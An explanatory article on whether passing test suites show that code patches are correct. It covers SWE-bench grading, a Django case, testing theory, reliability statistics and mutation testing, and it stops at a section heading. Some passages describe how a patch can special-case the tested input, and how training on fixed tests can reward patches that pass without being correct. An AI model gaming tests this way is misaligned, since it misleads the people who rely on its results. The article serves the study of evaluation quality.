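# How well test suites certify that software changes are correct

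## What it means for tests to certify a code change

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Most projects automate this with a test suite, which is code that runs parts of the program and compares the results with the expected ones. When someone proposes a change to the program (a patch), the project runs the suite, and if every test passes, people usually take that as evidence that the patch is correct. The strength of that evidence has long mattered to people who maintain software. It now also matters to people who build AI systems that write code, because they use the same tests to score and train those systems.

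### Tests and oracles

The working part of a test is an assertion: a condition that must hold when the program reaches it, or else the test fails. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, supplies a simple case. A user reported that its function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developer who fixed the bug added a test with this line:

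`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), where a reviewer gave the test the best possible rating because any valid fix would pass it. But the test uses only one input, so a patch that handled that string and still crashed on "(3*x)/(x-1)" would also pass.

A test of one component alone, like this one, is a unit test. An integration test runs several components together, for instance by sending a web request through a framework to a database and back. Unit tests run fast and show which component is faulty, while integration tests catch faults in how components work together. To keep a unit test isolated, developers often replace the neighbouring components with stand-ins called mocks. A regression test checks that working behaviour still works after a change. The `kernS` test became a regression test once the fix was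 in place, because it will fail if anyone reintroduces the bug.

Every assertion depends on a source of right answers, which testers call the test oracle. For `kernS`, the oracle is ordinary algebra. For a climate simulation or a search ranking, nobody has the right answer to hand, and working it out may take as much effort as writing the program did. This is the oracle problem. Testers get round it in part by comparing the program with an older version, or with another program that does the same job, or by checking a general property (sorting a sorted list should change nothing). These checks miss some errors. A computer can easily run a program on a million inputs, but someone still has to say which outputs are right. Patches make this harder because most are meant to change what the program does, so the old version cannot serve as the oracle for the behaviour being changed.

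### From a merged pull request to a graded task

Open-source developers have been writing oracles for years, though they think of them simply as tests. On GitHub, which hosts many of their projects, users report bugs and request features in "issues". Developers respond with pull requests, which are patches submitted for review, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. Careful developers include tests with their fixes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this history into a benchmark for language models.

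SWE-bench collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed at least one test file. It then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with "test" or a similar word in the path became the test patch, and everything else became the reference patch, which is the human solution.

Next, Jimenez and colleagues restored the repository to its state before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the reference patch and ran them again. A test that fails in the first run and passes in the second is a fail-to-pass test, which represents the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which represents behavior the fix should leave unchanged. They discarded candidates that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also discarded those whose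 first run produced errors suggesting that the tests called functions introduced by the reference patch, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

The model under examination receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the reference patch. Once the model has produced a patch, grading runs as follows:

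1. The grading program restores the old repository and installs it.
2. It applies the test patch, then the model's patch.
3. It runs the test files and reads the log.
4. It marks the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

Tests that fail even with the reference patch in place play no part in the score, including any that the reference patch itself broke.

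The median task in SWE-bench Verified has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, in a codebase of about 400,000 lines. So the evidence that a model fixed the issue is often a single test, though that test may contain several assertions. The protection against collateral damage is also narrower than it looks, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. A patch can therefore break a distant part of the program and still pass (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

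The format is still in use. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists descendants that cover Java and other languages, visual interfaces and longer tasks. Two of them recur in research on test quality: SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened in 2024, and the harder SWE-bench Pro. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on an AI system for software repair, still applies the 2023 rule that the issue-revealing tests must pass and the existing ones must keep passing.

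### Certificates, errors and unstable verdicts

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that a checker can verify mechanically and that guarantees the claim once verified. For example, the factorization 83 × 97 certifies that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding the factors may take work, but anyone can check them by multiplying, which always reveals a wrong pair.

Anyone can rerun a test suite that a code change has passed. A passing run shows only that the program gave results the assertions accept, on the tested inputs and in that environment. This is a much smaller claim than "the patch is correct," which covers every input the program may receive.

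A patch is correct if it behaves as required on all inputs, and it passes a test suite if every assertion in the suite holds. An ideal suite would pass a patch exactly when the patch is correct. Real suites sometimes pass incorrect patches (false acceptance) or fail correct ones (false rejection).

The developers' tests in SWE-bench can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as necessary but insufficient, which allows for the first error but assumes that every correct patch passes. A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn is a counterexample. A user had noticed that one method ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the argument, and their test requires a deprecation warning with particular wording, settled in a discussion that the model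 never sees. A patch that made the argument work would be a sensible answer to the issue, but it would fail. OpenAI gave this case as one reason for screening the benchmark.

False acceptance rates also differ in their denominator, which can be all the wrong patches or all the patches that passed. Suppose 40 of 100 patches are wrong, and a test suite passes 10 of those along with all 60 correct ones. The suite has accepted 25% of the wrong patches, and 14% of the patches it accepted are wrong. The 25% measures how well the suite catches this group of wrong patches. The 14% also depends on who wrote the patches, and it would fall if better programmers submitted them, even with the same tests.

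A suite can also pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on the next. Tests that cause this are called flaky, and they may depend on timing, a network connection or the order in which they run. Results can also vary between machines. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions tests that fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. To make results consistent, SWE-bench now grades patches inside Docker containers, which package the program with a fixed set of system software. This addresses differences between machines but helps less with tests that depend on timing or chance.

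### Four standards of correctness

Neither error means anything until someone has fixed *S*, and researchers have at least four candidates.

One standard for judging a code change is the issue text. It is the fairest standard for a model, which is given little else, but people write issues in a hurry. When OpenAI screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, reviewers flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements.

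Another standard is the behaviour of the reference patch. SWE-bench builds this standard in, because it compiles its lists of required tests by running that patch. The great practical advantage is that a researcher can run the reference patch on any new input and compare the results. But the patch also contains decisions nobody asked for, like the wording of scikit-learn's warning, and may contain bugs of its own.

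"Correct" can also mean that a change does what the maintainers intended, or that they would accept it. This is arguably what the word means in daily work, and it includes qualities that no test measures, such as readability and fit with the rest of the code. A researcher can find out whether a change meets this standard only by asking the maintainers or guessing from what they wrote.

Finally, a formal specification defines mathematically what the program must do, which allows proofs that cover all inputs. Few projects have one, and a specification may not match what people want.

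These standards measure different quantities, so the same patches will yield different error rates under them. Comparing each patch with the reference patch will count harmless differences as errors unless they are explicitly excluded. If maintainers judge the patches instead, the error rate will include objections unrelated to behaviour.

### A worked example: Django task 10973

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its `dbshell` command opens the command-line client for a site's database. For a PostgreSQL database, that client is `psql`, and Django has to pass it the password. Django's earlier code wrote the password to a temporary file and gave `psql` the file's location.

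The task began as a clean-up request, Django's *#30173* (2019). The number 10973 belongs to the pull request that answered it. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring suggested starting `psql` with Python's `subprocess.run` function, which can give the new program its own environment variables, and putting the password in the variable `PGPASSWORD`. Bowring argued that this "simplifies the code and makes it more reliable", but did not mention what type of value a password may be.

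The merged change, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, copies the current environment and then sets the password like this:

`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

The call to `str()` converts the password to text, which is necessary because Python does not accept a number as the value of an environment variable for a new program. If a site's settings file gives the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks, a version that lacks the conversion fails with an error before starting `psql`.

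The tests in the pull request check that the right password arrives in `PGPASSWORD`. They use "somepassword", "some:password" and "sésame", so the developers had considered colons and accented letters. But all three are already strings, which `str()` returns unchanged, so a patch behaves the same on them with or without the conversion. The tests also replace `subprocess.run` with a mock that records the environment and reports success, so Python's own type check never runs.

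Yu and colleagues found 25 AI-generated patches that leave out the conversion but still pass these tests. One came from the system at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. When the researchers added a test with an integer password, the reference patch passed and the patches without the conversion failed, because the number 123456 is not equal to the text "123456".

The 25 patches behave worse than the reference patch on at least one input, so they are wrong by that standard. But it is hard to call them wrong based on the issue text, because they do what Bowring asked. They also don't break anything that used to work, because the old code called `.replace()`, a text-only operation, on the password and would have failed on an integer too.

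It is unclear what the maintainers intended. In their comments on the ticket, they discuss some failing tests but not types, and the `str()` may be a deliberate safeguard or just habit, since the same function already converted the port number that way. There is some reason to want the safeguard, because people do put non-text values in their settings. In Django's *#34535*, a user reported that `dbshell` could crash when the name of a SQLite database was a path object. Anyone writing a formal specification would first have to decide whether "password" covers only text or anything a settings file can hold, and that decision alone would settle the question.

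Yu and colleagues class the patches as incorrect. That is defensible, because a user with an unquoted numeric password would hit a crash. But the fault is mild, and it counts as a fault mainly because the reference patch happened to handle the case.

### Why the question has grown

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested solved 1.96% of the tasks. If a few incorrect solutions had passed, it would have done little to change the conclusion that models could not do this work. By the end of 2025, the leading system scored 78.80% on SWE-bench Verified, and the top five were within 2.5 points of each other. With gaps that small, a grading error of a few points can change their ranking.

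The accuracy of tests matters even more now that some models are trained on test results. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues collected about 19,000 pull requests to train their own models, and used the roughly 10,000 that were short enough for the models to process. They did not require those pull requests to include tests, because the models learned by imitating the human patches. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, the model writes a patch, a computer runs the tests, and the training procedure rewards the model if they pass.

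This requires many tasks with working tests, and researchers have automated their production. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents a pipeline that builds the software environment for a GitHub issue and confirms that the tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. In one configuration, it produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average cost of $0.045 each. The SWE-bench team also offers SWE-smith, a dataset for training coding agents.

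A faulty patch that passes the tests adds one undeserved point to a benchmark score. When the tests are used for training, accepting that patch rewards the model and makes similar patches more likely, while rejecting a correct patch teaches the model to avoid a correct solution. Yu and colleagues suspect that rewards for faulty patches help explain why so many of those they examined fix the tested case but not closely related ones, although they ran no training experiment to confirm this.

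## What passing tests can prove: the theory

### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed how small a share of the possible inputs testing can cover. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Checking every pair would require 2^54 multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each.

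The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in use, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so its users need all of them to be right. Testers can try only a sample, which may miss a whole class of critical cases. This is why Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

People usually quote Dijkstra's remark without its condition that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, supplying inputs and seeing only the outputs. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure. An exception is a function with finitely many possible inputs, which a tester can prove correct by trying them all, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. This works for a function of one 8-bit number, which has 256 possible inputs, but soon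 becomes impractical as the inputs get larger.

Large programs also need much more reliable components than small programs do. Dijkstra estimated that if each component is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* components is correct with probability of roughly *p*^*N*. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem

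Five years later Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors after all. Their theorem concerns test criteria. A criterion is a rule for deciding which sets of tests are thorough enough, such as "every statement must run at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, give the two properties that the theorem needs:

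- A criterion is **reliable** if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program passes every one of them or fails every one.
- A criterion is **valid** if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid for a program, and the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, then the program is correct. Suppose the program had an error. It would fail some test set that satisfies the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is reliable, and this contradicts its having passed one.

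Suppose a programmer writes `x*x` by mistake in a function that should double its input. The result is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for every other number. The criterion "one test, using 0 or 2" is reliable, since the function always passes, but it is not valid. "One test, using any integer" is valid but not reliable, because the verdict depends on which integer the tester picks. "At least one input above 2" is both reliable and valid, because every such input exposes the bug.

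The example also shows why full code coverage doesn't prove that code is correct. The function has one statement and one path, and a test with the input 2 runs all of it and passes. Goodenough and Gerhart used examples to make the same point about testing every statement, predicate or path. Coverage also measures only code that exists, so it could not flag the Django patches that left out the `str()` conversion.

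Weyuker and Ostrand objected in 1980, as Zhu and colleagues report, that every criterion is already reliable or valid for any given program. If the program is correct, all test sets pass, so their results agree and the criterion is reliable. If the program is incorrect, either some test set that satisfies the criterion exposes the error, which makes the criterion valid, or all of them miss it, which makes the criterion reliable. Having only one of the properties is therefore no use, and the difficulty is knowing that a criterion has both. "At least one input above 2" looked good only because the bug was already known. Suppose the programmer now repairs the function for inputs below 1,000 and leaves `x*x` in place for the rest. An input of 3 passes and an input of 2,000 fails, so the criterion is no longer reliable. The properties depend on both the criterion and the program, so they have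 to be checked again after every patch.

### Howden's impossibility result

In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) proved that nobody can construct a procedure that takes any program and produces tests guaranteed to expose its errors. Howden called a set of tests "reliable" for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, which is a stronger sense of the word than Goodenough and Gerhart's.

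There is always a small set of tests that a program passes only if it is correct. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is right, any set will do. But it is hard to find such a set without first knowing whether the program is right.

No general procedure can produce a finite reliable test set for every program, because it would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Take any program M and write a second program that accepts a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and returns 1 if M has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the specification requires the second program to always return 0. The second program meets this specification exactly when M runs forever, so running a finite reliable test set for it would reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all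 programs.

The result does not rule out guarantees for restricted classes of programs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set, so squaring the number of candidate programs only doubles the bound. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* instead restricts the problem to control structures that a finite-state machine can model. Mutation testing relies on a looser assumption of this kind, that real programs are nearly correct.

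For an ordinary patch, nobody can list a finite set of variants that is certain to include it. The patch's author may have misread the issue or broken something in a distant file, and the possible results have no obvious limit. A tester who assumes that the patch is one of a thousand likely variants can get a proof, but it holds only if that assumption is true.

### Weyuker's axioms

After Howden, researchers largely gave up on ideal criteria and looked for usable ones. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, proposed axioms that any sensible rule for "enough testing" should satisfy. Some of the axioms are modest: every program should have an adequate test set, adding tests to an adequate set should leave it adequate, and an empty set should never be adequate. Weyuker showed that the axioms are consistent, but only two of the five published criteria she examined satisfied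 them all.

Two of the less obvious axioms apply directly to patches. Under antiextensionality, some programs compute the same function but need different tests. The developer of a reference patch writes tests with one implementation's special cases and boundaries in mind. A model may solve the same issue with a different algorithm that has different weak points, and the developer's tests may miss them. Under anticomposition, tests can be adequate for each of two components but inadequate for the two combined. The mocked Django test is a fair example, because it never reached Python's own type check.

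The axioms rule out some bad criteria, but a criterion can satisfy them and still be useless. For example, one could assign every program a unique number and call a test set adequate if it includes that number as an input. This absurd rule satisfies all the axioms described here, and a single test is always enough to meet it. Even for serious criteria, the exact relationship between meeting the criterion and the program being correct remained unclear in 1997, according to Zhu and colleagues.

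### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Statistics offers a weaker guarantee that a tester can actually obtain. Suppose a program fails on a share θ of the inputs it meets in real use. On one input drawn at random from that use, it passes with probability 1−θ. On *n* independent draws, it passes every time with probability (1−θ)^*n*. Now choose a small risk δ of being fooled by luck. If the program passes all *n* tests and

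(1−θ)^*n* ≤ δ,

the tester can exclude a failure rate of θ or more at confidence 1−δ. Solving for *n* gives ln δ / ln(1−θ), which is close to ln(1/δ)/θ when θ is small. For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the answer is 2,995, or about 3,000 passes without a failure. A failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

The 95% here means that if the failure rate were 0.001 or higher, a clean run of this length would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular program has a failure rate below 0.001, which also depends on how reliable such programs usually are. The bound never reaches zero, so it cannot establish correctness in the strict sense.

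Passing all of the 52 or so tests for a typical SWE-bench Verified task would exclude only failure rates above about 5.6%, even if the tests were random draws from real use. Developers instead choose inputs because they appeared in a bug report or are easy to check by hand. Several tests often check the same behaviour, as with Django's three passwords, so the second and third add little to the first. Developers also rewrite code until its tests pass, so the eventual pass is no surprise. A repair produces a new program, so the count of passes has to start again with fresh inputs.

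Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" when its inputs follow the program's actual use, and only representative testing supports the calculation. Such testing requires a record of how people use the program, which few projects keep, and an oracle for thousands of inputs that were not chosen for convenience.

Hand-picked tests may still be the better way to find bugs. A developer who knows that programmers often mishandle empty lists and leap years can find in ten tests a fault that thousands of random inputs would miss. But the developer cannot estimate the failure rate from those ten passes.

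### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

Random testing from real use also has a limit, which matters where a failure can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which typically must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program processes 360,000 inputs per flight, so it may fail on no more than about 2.8 in every 10^15 inputs.

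A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel cuts the expected wait for one failure to 114 years. Under the zero-failure bound, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 3.4 million years to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the standard.

One way engineers have tried to show that software meets the standard with less testing is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. Extending the trend, they found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

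Another method has separate teams write three versions of the program and lets the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This estimate depends on independence, which Knight and Leveson had tested by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Programmers given the same specification tend to make mistakes in the same places. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, the versions fail together a thousand times more often than they would if they were independent, and a century of testing would still probably not reveal it.

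The argument is about what people can measure, so the software could still be perfect. It also depends on how fast tests run compared with real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day, with tests lasting a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Modest levels are still useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate its most critical class of systems, although it states that the technique can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For a web framework, one failure in 10,000 uses may be good enough, and about 30,000 random tests could support that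 figure.

### From a pass to the probability that a patch is correct

Anyone reviewing a passing patch wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on three quantities: the share of submitted patches that are correct (π), the false rejection rate (*r*), and the share of incorrect patches that the suite passes (*f*). Out of all submitted patches, a share π(1−*r*) are correct and pass, and a share (1−π)*f* are incorrect and pass. So

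P(correct | pass) = π(1−*r*) / [π(1−*r*) + (1−π)*f*].

Suppose 60% of patches are correct, and the suite rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the incorrect ones. Of 100 patches, 57 correct ones and 12 incorrect ones pass. A passing patch is therefore correct with probability 57/69, or about 83%.

On harder tasks fewer patches are correct. The table keeps the same two error rates and changes only π.

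| Patches that are correct | Patches that pass | Passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 37% | 26% |

In the bottom row, almost three out of four passing patches are wrong, although the suite is as strict as in the rows above. The pass rate, which benchmarks report, overstates the true success rate slightly in the top row and more than threefold in the bottom row. In practice, the suite's error rates may also change with difficulty, in either direction. Wrong patches for hard tasks may crash at once, or they may fail in ways the developer never thought to test.

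*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts the formula in a form that is easier to use. The odds that a patch is correct after it passes are the prior odds multiplied by (1−*r*)/*f*. In the example, the multiplier is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.75, a probability of about 83%. Reducing false acceptance raises this probability far more than reducing false rejection. Eliminating false rejection would add less than a point, while halving false acceptance would raise the probability to 90%.

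A second suite with the same error rates would multiply the odds again and bring the probability to 94%, but only if its errors were independent of the first suite's. Tests by the same developer usually share the developer's blind spots. The probability may also have a ceiling. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) considers all programs that pass every test the reference program passes, and proves that if only some of them are acceptable, no finite number of tests can raise the probability of correctness above the acceptable share. For example, tests that check only return values cannot distinguish a good patch from one that returns the same values but also logs passwords.

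When a model writes the tests, the assertions may be wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to derive that a pass raises confidence in the program only if the probability that the assertion is valid exceeds 1/(1+*c*), where *c* is the average branch coverage. At 80% coverage this threshold is about 56%, so a pass on a test whose assertion has a 50% chance of being valid is mild evidence against the program. The derivation assumes that a valid test always exposes a fault when it runs the faulty path. This is false for the doubling function, where the input 2 runs the faulty path and still gives the right answer, so the real threshold is higher.

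### Checkers that hold against any author

The value *f* is an average over the incorrect patches that some group of authors wrote, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the suite. Other authors may write incorrect patches that pass the tests more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses this distinction to sort earlier work by whether a guarantee limits false acceptance for every strategy of the party making the claim, or only limits an average error.

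Interactive proofs, a central idea in theoretical computer science since the 1980s, give the stronger kind of guarantee. A prover claims that *y* is the right answer to a problem *x*. A verifier with limited computing power asks questions, some of them random, and then accepts or rejects. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two conditions as follows:

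- **Completeness:** some honest prover can convince the verifier of the right answer to every problem, with certainty.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, every wrong answer and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. The probability *s* comes from random choices in the interaction, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about typical provers. It can also be very small. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes proofs with a soundness error of 2^−σ for any chosen whole number σ; at σ = 20, that is about one in a million. The paper also defines a weaker variant, the interactive argument, which is guaranteed sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

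A check on matrix multiplication shows what the randomness contributes. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. Recomputing the product is slow, so the checker picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*v*) with C*v*, which is much faster. If C is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible vectors, so twenty independent random choices leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. This holds for every wrong C, however carefully constructed. But if the checker uses the same *v* every time, anyone who knows *v* can easily build a wrong C that always passes.

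Amit and colleagues used interactive proofs to define self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. They trained a small model to do this for greatest common divisors, which have short proofs. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, a prover can show that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3×18 − 1×48. Any number that divides both 18 and 48 must also divide the right-hand side, so it cannot exceed 6. No prover can produce a similar equation for the wrong answer 3, because every such combination of 18 and 48 is a multiple of 6.

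The model may still fail to produce a convincing proof, and how often it succeeds depends on which problems people pose. But the verifier's soundness holds for each individual answer. This matters to a user with a single answer, who can infer little about whether it is correct from the model's average accuracy.

A fixed test suite that leaves some inputs out has no soundness in this sense, because an author who knows the tests can write a program that returns the expected results on the tested inputs and does anything at all on the rest. For example, a patch to SymPy's `kernS` could check for the one string in the test and return the expected answer. Against such an author, the false acceptance rate is 100%. Hiding the tests helps, but an author who can submit repeatedly and see the verdicts still learns something about them. Even an author who learns nothing may succeed by luck. If each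 of ten incorrect attempts has an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns for this reason that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers.

Fresh random tests recover part of the guarantee. If the author must finish the program before the tester draws the inputs, the bound (1−θ)^*n* holds for any program, even one whose author wants to cheat. The bound limits only the failure rate, so the author can still hide a fault in rarely used inputs, such as a back door that opens for a single password. The tester also needs an oracle for every input drawn. Interactive proofs have a stricter version of this requirement, because the verifier must be designed for a precise definition of the right answer. Greatest common divisors have such a definition, but a GitHub issue usually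 doesn't unless someone writes a formal specification.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of a training method they proposed. If a sound verifier accepts a model's answers at a rate β, the model is correct at a rate of at least β−*s*, however it was trained. With a fixed test suite, however, training can raise the pass rate by raising *f*. If *f* rose from 30% to 60% in the earlier example while the share of correct patches stayed at 60%, the pass rate would rise from 69% to 81%, and the share of passing patches that are correct would fall from 83% to 70%.

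## Experiments on code coverage and mutation testing

To work out how likely a passing patch is to be correct, a reviewer needs *f*, the share of incorrect patches that pass the suite. Few projects can measure *f*, because doing so takes a large collection of patches already shown to be wrong. Developers instead rely on code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests run, and mutation testing, which measures how many deliberately planted faults they catch. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on whether suites that score well on these measures also catch more real bugs.

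### Coverage criteria

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers free to members who spend 50 or more. A programmer writes this function:

```
def delivery_fee(total, member):
    if member and total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The programmer adds three tests: a member who spends 80 pays 0, a non-member who spends 80 pays 5, and a member who spends 20 pays 5. Three common criteria measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the function:

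- **Statement coverage** is the share of statements that the tests run. The two tests with orders of 80 already run all three statements.
- **Branch coverage**, or decision coverage, is the share of each decision's outcomes that the tests produce. The same two tests make the `if` condition true once and false once, so this is also 100%.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The two orders of 80 differ only in membership, the two members' orders differ only in amount, and the fee changes both times, so the three tests satisfy it. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

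All three tests pass, and coverage is complete by every criterion. But a member who spends exactly 50 pays 5, because the programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`. None of the criteria requires a test at exactly 50.

### How mutation testing works

A mutation testing tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. The rules for changing the code are called mutation operators. Common operators replace an arithmetic or comparison sign, change a constant, alter a branch condition or delete a statement. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

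Six mutants of the delivery function give these results with the three tests:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed: the non-member who spends 80 pays 0 |
| `>` becomes `<` | Killed: the member who spends 80 pays 5 |
| `50` becomes `0` | Killed: the member who spends 20 pays 0 |
| `return 5` becomes `return -5` | Killed: the non-member who spends 80 pays −5 |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Survives |
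| `return 0` becomes `return -0` | Survives |

No test can kill the last mutant, because minus zero is zero. It behaves exactly like the original, which makes it an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones, here 4/5, or 80%. Counting the equivalent mutant would lower the score to 4/6, or 67%.

The `>=` mutant survives because the suite has no test with a member who spends exactly 50. To write that test, the programmer has to look up what such a member should pay. The correct answer is 0, but the program returns 5, so the test exposes the bug. The surviving mutant was the correct program. After the programmer fixes the comparison, the new test kills the mutant that changes `>=` back to `>`, and the score rises to 100%.

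A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the change, the change alters an intermediate value, the altered value affects the output, and an assertion checks the affected output. The original three tests fail to kill the `>=` mutant for two reasons. The non-member's test never reaches the comparison, because Python skips the second half of an `and` when the first half is false. The members' tests reach it, but with totals of 80 and 20 the original and mutated comparisons give the same result.

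A difference in an intermediate value can also disappear before it reaches the output. If the function checked the amount before the membership, a non-member's order of 50 would make the comparison true in the mutant and wrongly false in the original. The whole condition would still be false in both, so the fee would be 5 either way. Testers call this coincidental correctness. Even when the fees differ, as they do for a member who spends exactly 50, a test that asserted only that the fee is not negative would pass on both versions. Statement coverage would not reveal either problem, because it shows only that the tests reached the code.

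No tool can detect equivalent mutants in every program, although they are easy to spot in a four-line function. For any program M, we can write a function that runs M and then returns 0, and a mutant that returns 1 instead. The two return different values if M finishes, but they are equivalent if M runs forever, because neither returns anything. A tool that always recognized equivalent mutants would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

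Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) showed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that the undecidability of mutant equivalence also limits automatic test generation. If a tool could always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant, running those tests on a mutant would show whether it is equivalent. In practice, someone has to inspect the surviving mutants by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

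### The competent programmer and the coupling effect

Mutation testing relies on small changes, such as a changed comparison sign, although real bugs are often larger. The case for doing so rests on two hypotheses from the 1970s. The competent programmer hypothesis is that someone who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to a correct program. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described the second, the coupling effect, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. It says that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

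If both hypotheses held without exception, mutation testing could prove programs correct. The correct program would be close to the one under test, and tests that killed all the simple mutants would also tell the program under test apart from every other program close to it. It could therefore pass those tests only if it was correct.

Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which are simple programs that check a list of yes/no conditions against rules and carry out the matching rule's actions. Under certain assumptions, tests that kill every simple mutant of a table distinguish it from all other tables with the same conditions and actions. This requires at most twice as many tests as the table has entries. A table with 20 conditions and 30 rules would take at most 1,200 tests, while trying every input would take about a million.

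One of the assumptions is that no two rules have the same actions. Without it, the result can fail even for a small table. Budd and colleagues give two tables with four conditions each that agree on eight inputs. These inputs kill every mutant of one table, yet the tables differ on another input.

Nobody has a comparable proof for ordinary software, so experiments are needed to find out whether mutants predict real faults there. The competent programmer hypothesis can also fail when the programmer has misunderstood the task, since the program may then be far from a correct one.

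### Coverage when suite size is held fixed

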